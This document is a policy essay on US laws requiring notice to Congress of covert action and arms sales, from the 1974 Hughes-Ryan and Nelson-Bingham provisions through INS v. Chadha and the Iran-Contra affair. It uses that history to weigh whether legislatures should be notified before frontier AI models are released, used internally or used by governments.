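# Telling legislatures before powerful AI is deployed: lessons from covert action and arms sales

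## What a duty to notify a legislature is and how it can be judged

A notification duty is a legal duty to tell a legislature, or named members of it, about a decision. It does not by itself require their consent. Since 1974, United States law has required the president to notify Congress of covert action and large arms sales to other countries, in most cases before they go ahead. Covert action is government activity to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Lawmakers and researchers have since asked whether a similar duty should apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

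A US arms sale from September 2026 shows what a notice looks like. *US approves $5 billion sale of precision bombs and guidance kits* (Nukta, 2026) reports that the State Department approved the sale, to Saudi Arabia, on 4 September. The sale went to Congress as Transmittal 26-35, and UK Defence Journal listed its contents as 10,004 guidance kits and 10,004 bombs, about half of them 2,000-pounders. Two weeks later, *Markey Moves to Block $5B US Bombs Sale to Saudi Arabia* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts was trying to stop it. He had the chance because the law requires the president to describe such a sale to Congress and then wait 30 days before making the buyer a formal offer.

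OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023. It had finished training the model the previous August and spent the months in between testing and adjusting it. Microsoft had already built a version into its Bing search engine in February. No federal statute required either company to tell Congress about the model at any point, and any member who heard about it early did so because the company chose to tell them. Whether Congress should be told about such a model in advance, as it is about bomb sales, depends largely on what Congress has gained from being told about those sales.

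### Notice, consultation, consent and veto

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100, and committees do most of the detailed work. A member of the majority party chairs each committee, and the senior member from the other party is usually called the ranking member. Notices of arms sales go to the Speaker of the House and the two foreign affairs committees. Notices of covert action go to the two intelligence committees, whose members learn about it in classified briefings, which are closed sessions where officials describe secrets that members may not repeat outside.

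Notification means only telling legislators about an action. Consultation means asking for their views before acting, with no promise to follow them. Federal law sometimes requires both. Before using one special power to make arms sales that other laws would forbid, the president must "consult with" four committees and also give them a written justification. Consent goes further, because the action cannot start until the legislature agrees, as when the Senate votes on a treaty. A veto is a power to stop an action that would otherwise go ahead, so a legislature that does nothing lets the action through, whereas doing nothing blocks it when consent is required.

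Under the rules set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024), a guide by Congress's own research staff, the executive branch may proceed with a sale after giving notice unless Congress passes a law against it. Press reports often blur this difference between notice and approval. Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026), a Reuters story about 48 F-35 aircraft, wrongly said the deal "still needs congressional approval". Al-Monitor's *Trump administration approves $24B sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026) correctly described the sequence as formal notice, a 30-day review period, and a chance for Congress to pass a joint resolution of disapproval.

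That resolution would block the notified sale. Both chambers must pass it, and the president can veto it like any other bill. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Congress could once block a sale by concurrent resolution, which never went to the president, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision ended that. Since the president has usually just proposed the sale, opponents should expect a veto and need to plan for two thirds from the start.

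Congress came close to blocking an arms sale in 1986. The Senate voted 73 to 22, and the House 356 to 62, against President Reagan's plan to sell Sidewinder, Harpoon and Stinger missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of the number needed. The Sidewinder and Harpoon sales went ahead, but on the day of his veto Reagan had dropped the Stingers, the shoulder-fired missiles that had drawn the most controversy.

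Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, but the 1986 case suggests that counting blocked sales is too crude a way to judge the duty to notify. The Congressional Research Service credits congressional opposition with changing the timing and contents of some sales, and thinks it may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. Dissuasion is much harder to check than the changes, which are on the record, because Congress receives no notice of a sale that nobody proposes.

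### Four questions to ask of any notification duty

Four practical things matter more than the wording of a notification law: when notice comes, who may see and discuss it, what the legislature can do with it, and how the executive can avoid giving it.

Prior notice is notice given before the action starts. Neither American system provides notice before the president has decided to act. He formally submits an arms sale only once he is prepared to go through with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), he authorises a covert action by signing a written statement called a finding, which the intelligence committees receive as soon as possible after he has approved the action. If there is no time to write a finding first, he must produce one within 48 hours.

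Notice at the time of an action is weaker than advance notice. A president who declares that an emergency requires an immediate arms sale can notify Congress and proceed at once, so members learn of the deal as it happens. A later report is weaker still. Some reports can only come later, since nobody can give advance notice of an intelligence failure. But the Defense Department also often reports sensitive activities in support of a larger military operation only after those activities have begun.

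The timing of notice matters because stopping an action does more harm the later it happens. Congress can in principle pass an ordinary law to stop an arms sale at any time until delivery, but once the two governments have signed a contract, doing so may damage relations with the buyer and leave the United States liable for breaking the agreement. Thirty days' notice is useful largely because it lets Congress act before those risks arise. Congress may still have little time, because the review period continues during a recess and lasts only 15 days for sales to NATO members and five other close partners.

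Who may see a notice is a separate question from who may discuss it. Anyone can read the announcements of major government-to-government arms sales. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that transmits the notices to Congress, used to post these announcements on its website, and new ones go on the State Department's site under an executive order of February 2026. Covert action findings are secret and normally reach only the two intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may confine them to the Gang of Eight, the four party leaders in Congress and the four senior members of those committees. Legislators who are notified of a finding cannot discuss the operation with constituents, outside experts or most colleagues.

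What the legislature can do varies just as much. Under a fast procedure in the arms export law, a senator who favours a disapproval resolution can ask the full Senate to take it up if the foreign relations committee has not reported it within ten days. House members have no equivalent way around their committee. There is no special procedure for disapproving a finding. Members who dislike one can object in private or try to cut off its funding, but funding is hard to cut off. Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence at Stanford University, told the political scientist Henry Farrell that intelligence committee members have complained for years of agencies going around them. When they try to cut a programme, the agency persuades the appropriations committees, which share control of the budget, to restore it.

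A government can avoid notifying the legislature without breaking the law. Every notification duty has a threshold, the value or other measure above which notice is compulsory. For US arms sales to most countries, the threshold is $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other articles and services. In November 2026 Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that the State Department was adding a support package for Ukraine's F-16 fighters, worth about $622 million, to an earlier sale that had been too small to require notice. The case shows how a supply arrangement can begin without notice to Congress and require it only after growing, though nothing in the report suggests that anyone kept the earlier sale small on purpose.

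Officials can also invoke an emergency or put the activity in a different legal category. Traditional military activities, for example, are exempt from the notice rules for covert action even when the two look much the same in practice. Members of Congress have complained that the military stretches one such label, "operational preparation of the environment", to cover work that the intelligence committees would otherwise oversee. Officials can also simply conceal an activity, which no wording of the law can prevent.

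### Police patrols and fire alarms

Congress cannot watch the whole executive branch, so it has to choose where to look. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of choosing. On a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to catch violations and discourage more of them. It reads documents, commissions studies, makes field visits and holds hearings. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe all of these as costly. With "fire alarms", Congress waits for complaints from citizens and interest groups. It sets up rules and procedures that let them examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating the law, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

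McCubbins and Schwartz found that fire alarms were the more common method. They did not regard this as neglect, because people with a stake in a decision will watch it closely anyway, and relying on them takes Congress far less work than patrolling. Joel Aberbach, another political scientist, collected later data in which patrols had become the more visible method, at least in domestic policy. He attributed this to voters who had lost faith in government and rewarded members of Congress for inspecting it.

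Secrecy weakens the argument for relying on alarms, because it leaves few people able to raise them. Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, a history of congressional oversight of intelligence, found that patrolling had been the norm since 1975. This was because alarms were rare, not because members were unusually diligent. Few interest groups follow the intelligence agencies, and secrecy keeps most of their work from reporters. Johnson counted roughly three years of intense, alarm-driven investigation between 1975 and 2003. Newspaper stories prompted two of the four episodes he lists, including the one over the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. Intelligence failures prompted the other two. One followed a failure in Somalia and the discovery of a Russian mole in the CIA, and the other followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

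According to an article in War on the Rocks, watchdog groups, think tanks, journalists and lobbyists support the oversight work of other committees, while the intelligence committees do most of theirs in classified form. In a separate interview with Farrell, Zegart called briefings "the heart of intelligence oversight" because members have so few other places to learn what an agency is doing.

Oversight therefore depends mostly on the patrols, and the legislators who conduct them are rather poorly motivated. Zegart argues that they have little electoral reason to do the work, because serving on the intelligence committees takes a great deal of time, brings no jobs or projects to a member's district, and gives the member little to talk about at home. The House also limits how long members may serve on its committee, so they tend to leave at about the point when they have learned the subject.

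A notification duty can support either method, depending on who receives the notice. A public notice of an arms sale supports fire alarms, because human rights groups, rival governments and reporters can read it and have 30 days to object before the deal closes. A secret finding supports only patrols. A few members learn of something worth inspecting, but they have to judge the official account of it without the outside help that a senator opposing a bomb sale can get.

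### Three things an AI notice might concern

McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about government agencies, but private companies build most frontier models. "Deployment" can mean that a company releases a model to the public, that the company uses it internally, or that a government uses it. One model may go through all three, in any order. A law that treated them as a single event would cause problems, because each involves different decision-makers and different legal objections.

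A duty to notify is hard to apply to a public release because no official decides anything. For private arms sales, the law attaches the duty to an export licence. A company needs one to sell weapons directly to a foreign buyer, and the president must notify Congress 30 days (or, for close allies, 15) before the State Department issues it. If a company needs no licence to release a model, Congress would have to create some official step for the duty to attach to, or bind the company directly. A company forced to wait might also object on free speech grounds, since American courts have sometimes treated software code as protected expression. Secrecy is less of an obstacle, because the public is about to get the model anyway. Outsiders can test it and raise alarms, but if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, nobody can recall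 them.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It has no buyer, no shipment and often no obvious first day. GPT-4 existed inside OpenAI for about seven months before the public could use it. A lawyer could defend several dates as the start of its deployment: the end of training, the first use by staff outside the testing team, or the first time employees relied on it for ordinary work. A notification law would have to specify which one counts. It would also have to protect trade secrets, because a company will not want to give them to a committee without a promise of confidentiality. Such a promise would bring back the weakness of secret intelligence oversight, in which a few members are informed and nobody outside can help them unless an employee chooses to speak up.

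A government's own use of AI most resembles what the two older duties cover, since the executive would be telling the legislature about its own conduct. The main legal dispute would be over the separation of powers, specifically how much advance warning Congress can demand from a president who claims constitutional authority over the armed forces and state secrets. Congress could build on existing rules. A covert action that uses cyber capabilities already needs a finding like any other, and a directive already says that intelligence agencies should report new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier practice. An AI system for sifting intercepted messages might well qualify. If the armed forces used the same system to help choose targets in an openly acknowledged campaign, the covert action rules would probably not apply, and Congress might hear about it only afterwards.

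## 1974 to 1981: the first notification laws for covert action and arms sales

The U.S. Congress put both notification duties in the Foreign Assistance Act of 1974, with covert action in section 32 and arms sales in section 45. President Gerald Ford signed it on 30 December. Attaching the duties to an aid bill probably helped protect them from a veto, because a president who vetoed the bill would also have lost the aid money.

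### Why Congress acted in 1974

Before 1974 the CIA told a few legislators about covert action when it chose to. According to a CIA paper on the period, directors told senior committee members about large projects as a courtesy, at about the time the projects began. The first documented case of prior notice is the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, according to *The Agency and the Hill*, the CIA's 2008 history of its relations with Congress. Some legislators preferred to know little. John Stennis, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in 1971 that if a country had an intelligence agency, you had to "shut your eyes some and take what is coming".

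Covert action in Chile made that attitude hard to defend. In 1970 President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende, a Marxist who had narrowly won the most votes, from becoming president. The agency paid for propaganda, supported Allende's main rival and, in a separate effort, tried to arrange a military coup. Its records give no sign that it told any of its congressional subcommittees. When a Senate committee asked about Chile in February 1973, Richard Helms, the former CIA director, denied that the agency had passed money to Allende's opponents.

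The truth became public because House rules let any member read committee testimony. In April 1974 William Colby, by then the director, described the propaganda and political work to a House subcommittee in closed session, and told only its chairman about the coup attempt. Representative Michael Harrington of Massachusetts, who was not on the subcommittee, read the testimony and took the substance to the press.

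The story broke in the last stages of the Watergate scandal, and several members introduced bills to restrict or end covert action. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Senate Roll Call Votes* lists a vote on 2 October 1974 on Senator James Abourezk's amendment to abolish the CIA's covert operations. The amendment failed. Senator Harold Hughes of Iowa made a milder proposal that would let the CIA continue covert operations if the president took personal responsibility for each one and Congress was told about it.

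Arms sales had a similar history. A 1968 law let the president sell weapons abroad almost freely, requiring only a twice-yearly report on significant sales and limiting transfers to Africa and Latin America. Nixon then secretly decided to sell advanced weapons to Iran, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, as Tompa (1986) recounts in *The Arms Export Control Act and Congressional Codetermination over Arms Sales*. Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin complained that Americans had learned of the 1973 sales to the Gulf only because reporters picked up a French news agency's story and pressed the State Department to confirm it.

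Nelson's deeper worry was that arms sales could lead to another Vietnam. Advanced weapons needed many American technicians to maintain them, and he thought that sending technicians to unstable regions could be the first step towards war. Many of his colleagues were also uneasy about the scale of the trade. Elsewhere in the 1974 act, Congress called the recent growth in arms transfers to developing countries "a cause for grave concern".

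### The Hughes-Ryan Amendment

The covert action provision took its name from Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan of California. It barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations, except those meant solely to gather intelligence, "unless and until" the president found each one important to national security. He also had to describe each operation and its scope to the appropriate committees of Congress "in a timely fashion".

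The finding made it harder for a president to deny knowing about an operation. A Senate investigation under Frank Church soon established that American officials had plotted to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, but it found no written record showing that Presidents Eisenhower or Kennedy had specifically authorised any assassination. The amendment only partly solved this problem because it did not require the finding to be in writing.

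Congress also did not define "timely". Hardly anyone seems to have read the law as requiring the CIA to tell Congress before spending money on an operation, though a strict reader could have applied "unless and until" to the report as well as the finding. A House investigation under Otis Pike recommended that the CIA director notify Congress within 48 hours of an operation's implementation, which suggests that even the agency's critics expected some notices to come after an operation had begun.

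The amendment applied only to the CIA, and not during a declared war or a military operation under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into hostilities. The word "operation" allowed further exceptions. Bruemmer and Silverberg, writing as the agency's general counsel and his assistant, explain in *The Impact of the Iran-Contra Matter on Congressional Oversight of the CIA* (1988) that Congress never defined the word, and that the CIA concluded it needed no finding for counterintelligence or for some kinds of covert support to other departments. The Justice Department agreed, and the agency told the intelligence committees its interpretation.

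At first, the armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs committees in each chamber received notice, six committees in all. The number rose to eight when the Senate created an intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. Bruemmer and Silverberg put the total number of members and aides involved at more than 200, but far fewer seem to have heard anything useful. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who said "We were 'established eunuchs'," recalled that only the chairman, the ranking member and one or two aides got short oral briefings, and that they could not tell the rest of the committee what they had heard.

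The first big test was Angola, which was about to gain independence from Portugal. In July 1975 Ford signed a finding to increase support for two groups fighting a Soviet-backed movement there, and the CIA briefed the six committees. Dick Clark, a senator from Iowa who had been briefed, travelled to Africa in August and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was supporting one of the two groups. Press reports followed, and Colby publicly denied that the United States was sending weapons directly. In November he acknowledged in a closed Senate session that the United States was supplying arms, in some cases through other governments. The New York Times reported his testimony the next day.

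Clark then proposed ending the operation's funding, and both chambers agreed within weeks. Ford signed the ban on 9 February 1976. According to the CIA history, Congress had never before ended a covert action by cutting off its funds. The official notice gave Clark a reason to look at Angola, but he turned against the operation because of what he learned on his own trip and from the press. In 1978, after a former CIA officer published further allegations, the Senate intelligence committee drafted a report accusing the agency of "misinforming and misleading the Congress" about the Angola operation.

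### Leaks, Iran and the 1980 Act

One reason the CIA disliked Hughes-Ryan was the workload it created. The law required a presidential finding for all covert action, however minor, and the Church investigation counted more than 900 major projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975. Frank Carlucci, the CIA's deputy director, told the House intelligence committee in September 1978 that the agency's capacity for covert action was "moribund" as a result. The committees accepted a compromise in which the president could sign broad findings for routine, low-risk work, with a detailed description of the activities attached. Risky or expensive operations still needed their own findings.

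The other complaint was that each extra person who knew of an operation might leak it, and exposure could get people killed. Two leaks gave this argument some support. Harrington had gone to the press over Chile, and somebody had leaked Colby's testimony on Angola. But more than 50 senators had received information about the CIA's war in Laos during the years it lasted. Senator Stuart Symington, who had long supported the programme, publicly called it "a secret war" only in 1971, when support for the Vietnam War was collapsing. Three cases prove little, but they suggest that members kept secrets best when they agreed with the policy. If so, the operations that most need a second opinion are also the most likely to leak, which is a problem for both sides.

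The dispute reached a crisis over two operations in Iran. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took 66 hostages, while six other Americans hid with Canadian diplomats. A CIA team posing as a film crew flew the six out in January 1980. A military attempt to rescue the hostages, with CIA agents helping on the ground, failed in April. Both operations required notice under Hughes-Ryan, but President Carter's administration told no committee about either until it was over.

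Most members of the intelligence committees said afterwards that they understood why they had not been told. But Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, took the silence as a sign that the administration did not trust them. He suggested telling a smaller group next time, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know. Congress's basic reply to the argument about leaks was likewise that the president should tell fewer people, rather than no one, if the audience was too large.

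The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 put that reply into law, leaving only the two intelligence committees with a right to notice of covert action. None of the six committees that lost this right objected publicly. In return, the act strengthened the two committees' right by requiring every department and agency, not just the CIA, to keep them "fully and currently informed", including about any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". According to the Senate report on the bill, this meant telling them when the president signed a finding.

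The act also created the Gang of Eight option, which let the president limit prior notice to those eight members when he judged it essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". The bill's sponsors saw this as a short delay. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the floor, said the eight would decide when to inform the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) found that the committees' later rules did not appear to contain these procedures, so the delay had no clear end.

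It is unclear how often presidents used the option in its early years. Bruemmer and Silverberg wrote in 1988 that the executive had not used it. But the CIA's history describes a November 1985 finding on aid to Angolan rebels that went to the eight instead of the full committees.

The administration did not accept that the president must always notify even the eight in advance. On 6 May 1980, soon after the failed rescue, the CIA's general counsel, Daniel Silver, told senators that in highly unusual cases the president might give no prior notice to anyone in Congress. He relied on the bill's opening words, which limited the duty to what was consistent with the president's constitutional powers and with protecting secret sources and methods.

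Several members disputed this, arguing that the opening words merely recognised that both branches had constitutional powers no statute could change. Representative Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee, said the bill left the Constitution as it found it. Huddleston added that only a constitutional claim, not a general concern for sources, could justify withholding notice of a covert operation. Congress left the dispute unresolved and added a clause requiring a president who had given no prior notice to inform both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why. The undefined phrase from 1974 thus remained as the fallback, and it caused serious trouble in the Iran-Contra affair a few years later.

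Congress also chose not to give itself a veto over covert actions. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee secured a clause making clear that they did not need the committees' approval. Congress could apply pressure through the budget, but only slowly, because the CIA usually pays for the start of an operation from a contingency reserve that Congress refills each year. The Gang of Eight could try to persuade the committees not to refill it, but they would have to tell other members about the operation.

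The committees did not always get updates on an operation after being notified of the finding. In 1979 they learned of Carter's finding to support moderates in Nicaragua, but officials refused their requests for later briefings on the work, citing a "presidential embargo". Boland sent a furious letter to the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, who got the White House to lift the embargo.

### From Nelson-Bingham to the Arms Export Control Act

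From the beginning, Congress gave itself the power to block arms sales. Nelson first proposed in 1973 that either chamber be able to block a sale alone. The Senate passed his plan 44 to 43, but the House rejected a similar amendment by Representative Jonathan Bingham of New York. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the idea while the United States was airlifting weapons to Israel during the Yom Kippur War. In 1974 Nelson proposed a version that required both chambers to object, and it passed without the support of the congressional leadership.

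The Nelson-Bingham Amendment covered government-to-government sales of $25 million or more. Nelson chose that figure because it was the price of a squadron of F-5E fighters, a popular export. Before making a formal offer, the president had to send Congress a statement naming the buyer, the price and the items. Congress then had 20 calendar days to stop the sale by concurrent resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each chamber. The law already contained the emergency exception.

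In May 1975 the Ford administration planned to sell Hawk air defence missiles to Jordan. According to Tompa, it stonewalled requests for information and intended to send the formal notice just before the summer recess, leaving Congress little time to respond. The tactic angered members who might have accepted the sale, and the opposition forced Ford to change it substantially. The case also showed that a president could easily time a notice to waste most of a 20-day review period.

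Legislators found other faults. The administration classified many of the notices, so few people could debate them. The notice requirement did not cover sales under $25 million or any commercial sales by arms companies. The most basic problem was that notices arrived when negotiations were nearly finished.

An informal promise gave Congress earlier notice of arms sales. On 18 February 1976 Lieutenant General H. M. Fish, who ran the Pentagon's arms sales agency, wrote to Senator Hubert Humphrey committing the Defense Department to give Congress preliminary, classified notice of planned sales. The Congressional Research Service traces today's informal notices to that letter. Tompa describes the arrangement as a "gentlemen's agreement" that gave Congress 20 days' warning before the formal notice. Members could now object before the administration had publicly committed itself to a buyer, but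 the public could not see the early notice. Although no statute required the practice, it later became the basis for the holds that senior committee members place on sales.

Congress meanwhile wrote a much tougher bill, S. 2662. It lengthened the review period to 30 days and lowered the threshold for major defence equipment to $7 million. It also extended the congressional veto to commercial sales and to transfers from one foreign country to another, and capped total arms exports at $9 billion a year. The Senate passed the final version by 51 to 35 and the House by 215 to 185, both well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

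Ford vetoed the bill on 7 May 1976. In his veto message, printed by the U.S. Senate, he argued that letting a bare majority of Congress review or end programmes by concurrent resolution violated his constitutional authority to conduct foreign relations. His staff looked for a way round the problem. Les Janka, an aide, asked about letting the president waive such a resolution, writing, "Is this a fig leaf that will work?" His note is filed with *Security Assistance Legislation*, a memorandum to Ford from Scowcroft, the national security adviser.

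The Arms Export Control Act, which Ford signed on 1 July 1976, was the compromise. Congress gave up the spending cap and most of the new vetoes. It kept the veto over government-to-government sales, with 30 days' notice and thresholds of $7 million for major equipment and $25 million for other articles and services. Each notice now had to include an analysis of the weapon's capabilities, the sale's effect on the buyer and on American readiness, and the number of Americans needed to support the weapon. Companies still had to report their own large sales to Congress through the executive, but Congress could not veto them. But most sales of major equipment worth over $25 million to countries outside NATO had to go through the government, which made them subject to the veto. Ford accepted these terms but reserved his position on whether the veto was constitutional.

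Members freely introduced resolutions under the new power. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists 61 that senators introduced on 7 September 1976, objecting to sales to countries from Norway to Pakistan. Neither chamber passed any of them. Of the 172 concurrent resolutions against arms sales that the *Fact Sheet* identifies, only three got out of committee.

Congress extended the veto to transfers between foreign countries in 1977 and to commercial sales in 1980, when it also set a $200 million threshold for design and construction services. In 1981 it doubled the two main thresholds to $14 million and $50 million and introduced the 15-day review period, at first only for NATO members, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. The thresholds have not changed since for most buyers, so inflation has steadily extended the duty to notify Congress to sales that are smaller in real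 terms.

### The AWACS vote of 1981

Only one concurrent resolution reached a vote in both chambers. It concerned President Reagan's 1981 proposal to sell Saudi Arabia five E-3A AWACS aircraft, which carry radar and can direct fighters over a wide area. The package also included Sidewinder missiles, refuelling aircraft and equipment for Saudi F-15s. Israel and its American supporters feared that the radar could track Israeli planes, and other critics worried that hostile parties could obtain the technology.

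On 14 October the House voted 301 to 111 against the sale. A Senate majority of even one vote would have blocked it, and Reagan could not veto that decision, so he had to win over senators beforehand.

Reagan did so partly by promising, in a letter to Howard Baker, by now the Senate majority leader, not to transfer the aircraft until he had certified to Congress that Saudi Arabia had agreed to certain conditions. These included sharing the data the aircraft collected, protecting the technology, and, unless the United States agreed otherwise, keeping out other countries' personnel and flying the planes only within Saudi airspace. On 28 October the Senate rejected the resolution by 52 votes to 48, so three senators changing sides would have blocked the sale.

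Reagan won partly because of the promises, but also because his party controlled the Senate and he lobbied senators hard. The Pentagon would probably have wanted some of the conditions anyway. But the voting rule gave undecided senators unusual bargaining power. Reagan needed 50 senators to defeat a concurrent resolution, because a tied vote would have failed, and he had 52. Under the present system of joint resolutions, 34 would have been enough to sustain a veto, so a president now has much less reason to make concessions to undecided senators.

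The Supreme Court ended legislative vetoes of this kind in 1983, before any of the aircraft had been delivered, but the concessions won through that procedure survived. In 1985 Congress wrote Reagan's commitments into an ordinary law, section 131 of the International Security and Development Cooperation Act, which required him to certify that the conditions had been met before Saudi Arabia could receive the planes.

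## 1983 to 1991: the end of the legislative veto and the Iran-Contra affair

Congress lost its veto over arms sales in a case about an expired student visa. Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States to study in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge allowed him to remain, but the law let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision. In December 1975 the House overruled the decisions for Chadha and five others, out of 340 cases it had reviewed. It held no debate and took no recorded vote, and members had not received a printed copy of the resolution.

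Chadha fought his deportation and won in the Supreme Court in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the House had in effect made law, because its vote changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and the president to have the chance to veto it. Burger found only four cases in which one chamber may act alone with the force of law: bringing an impeachment, trying one, approving appointments and approving treaties.

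In Chadha's case the House had bypassed both the Senate and the president. The arms sales veto bypassed only the president, since a concurrent resolution had to pass both chambers, but Burger's reasoning made it invalid too. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win but worried that the ruling was too broad, because it would apparently end "every use of the legislative veto" in hundreds of statutes. He would have held only that the House had wrongly acted as a court by judging individual cases. That narrower ruling might well have left the arms sales veto in place, because blocking a sale of aircraft to a foreign government is not much like judging a person's case.

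The Supreme Court struck out the legislative veto but left the attorney general's power to suspend deportations in place. Under the same approach, presidents kept the power to sell weapons that Congress had delegated to them and still had to notify Congress of sales, but Congress could no longer block a sale by concurrent resolution. In February 1986 Congress amended the Arms Export Control Act to require a joint resolution instead.

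The amendment made blocking a sale much harder, because the president can veto a joint resolution. If every member votes, the numbers are:

| | Concurrent resolution (before *Chadha*) | Joint resolution after a veto (since 1986) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to block a sale | 51 senators and 218 representatives | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
| Votes needed to save it | 50 senators or 218 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives |

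Absences lower these figures slightly, since the two-thirds rule counts only members who vote. The president needs to sustain a veto in only one chamber, so he can concentrate on the one where his party is stronger.

### Jordan in 1985 and Saudi Arabia in 1986

Congress had already tried ordinary lawmaking before the amendment required it. In 1985 it passed a joint resolution on President Reagan's planned arms sales to Jordan, and Reagan accepted it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the resolution led him to postpone a major sale at least until early 1986. Of the 102 joint resolutions of disapproval that the service had counted by May 2022, this was the only one to become law. The service does not count the sale as blocked, because the resolution only delayed it.

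The Jordan case suggests that a joint resolution works best when the president can accept its terms. Because Reagan did not veto the resolution, its supporters did not need the two-thirds majority required to override him. The postponement also left him free to propose the sale again when political conditions had improved.

The Saudi missile sale of 1986 was a harder test because Reagan was not willing to wait. On 8 April he notified Congress that he planned to sell 1,700 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, and 200 Stinger launchers with 600 reloads. The 30-day review period ran until 8 May. The Senate voted against the sale on 6 May and the House the next day, so Congress finished with about a day to spare. The House first voted on its own version, then passed the Senate's by voice vote so a single text could go to the president.

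Reagan vetoed it on 21 May and dropped the Stingers from the sale in a letter to Robert Dole, the Senate majority leader. On 5 June the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

In May the opponents had won 73 of the 95 votes cast in the Senate, well over two thirds. All 100 senators voted in June, so at least seven who had opposed the sale in May must have changed sides. The totals cannot show why, but Reagan's letter had given them a reason. The House, where 85 per cent of those voting had opposed the sale, never voted on an override because the Senate's attempt had already failed.

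The override vote came 58 days after the notice, almost twice the length of the review period. Under the old procedure, the two votes in early May would have blocked the whole sale, including the Sidewinders and Harpoons, but Congress instead got only the Stingers removed.

### The secret sales to Iran

In the same month as that veto, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, flew to Tehran with parts for HAWK anti-aircraft missiles. Congress had received no notice of the shipment, either as an arms sale or as a covert action. House and Senate select committees later reconstructed what had happened. Their findings appear in *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1988), an abridged edition of the report they issued in November 1987.

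The affair began with seven American hostages in Lebanon, whose captors had ties to Iran. In the summer of 1985 Israel proposed selling American-made missiles to Iran in return for the hostages' release and the prospect of better relations. Reagan agreed, but he signed no finding before the shipments. Israel delivered 504 TOW anti-tank missiles in August and September, and the captors freed one hostage.

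The CIA became directly involved in November, when an airline it secretly owned carried 18 HAWK missiles from Israel to Iran. The cover story was that the plane held oil-drilling equipment. John McMahon, the agency's deputy director, learned of the flight only afterwards. "I said, for Christ's sake, we can't do that without a Finding," he recalled. Stanley Sporkin, the CIA's general counsel, drafted a Finding that day.

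Reagan signed Sporkin's finding on 5 December 1985. It authorised the CIA to help private parties free the hostages and allowed weapons to go to Iran as part of the effort. It also declared that all earlier actions by American officials "are hereby ratified", an attempt to legalise the November flight after the fact. The finding ordered the CIA's director not to brief Congress until the president told him to. John Poindexter, who had just replaced McFarlane as national security adviser, had the only signed copy kept in a White House safe. He destroyed it almost a year later because it described a plain trade of arms for hostages, which he thought would embarrass Reagan.

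A second finding followed a month later. The CIA lawyer who wrote the first draft included the standard instruction to report the operation to the intelligence committees. Sporkin bracketed that instruction and wrote an alternative above it, telling the director not to report the operation, so that the president would have to choose. Reagan signed a version on 6 January 1986, not realising that Poindexter had shown it to him only for discussion.

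On 17 January Reagan signed the final version of the finding, which added "third parties" to those the CIA could assist. Poindexter described the plan to him aloud, and Reagan did not read the accompanying memorandum. The United States began selling missiles directly to Iran under this finding.

### How covert action law displaced arms sales law

Keeping the operation from the intelligence committees did not get around the Arms Export Control Act. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, had raised this problem at a White House meeting on 7 December. His department's staff had found no way to send American weapons to Iran, directly or through Israel, without telling Congress. George Shultz, the secretary of state, remembered Reagan replying that the American people would never forgive him if he failed to free the hostages "over this legal question".

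Oliver North, a Marine officer, ran the operation from the staff of the National Security Council, a White House advisory body. He first planned to stay below the threshold for notifying Congress. Israel would send its own missiles to Iran and buy replacements from the United States. In a December memorandum, North warned that any single purchase over $14.9 million would normally require notice to Congress, though the threshold was actually $14 million. His notes from January describe splitting the purchases into lots below the limit.

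Attorney General Edwin Meese advised that the United States should sell the weapons itself instead of having Israel ship them. The Pentagon would transfer missiles to the CIA under the Economy Act, which covers dealings between government departments, and the CIA would pass them on as part of a covert action. Meese relied on a 1981 opinion by his predecessor, William French Smith, that the CIA could lawfully sell weapons obtained this way to other countries. On this view, the Arms Export Control Act and its reporting rules did not apply.

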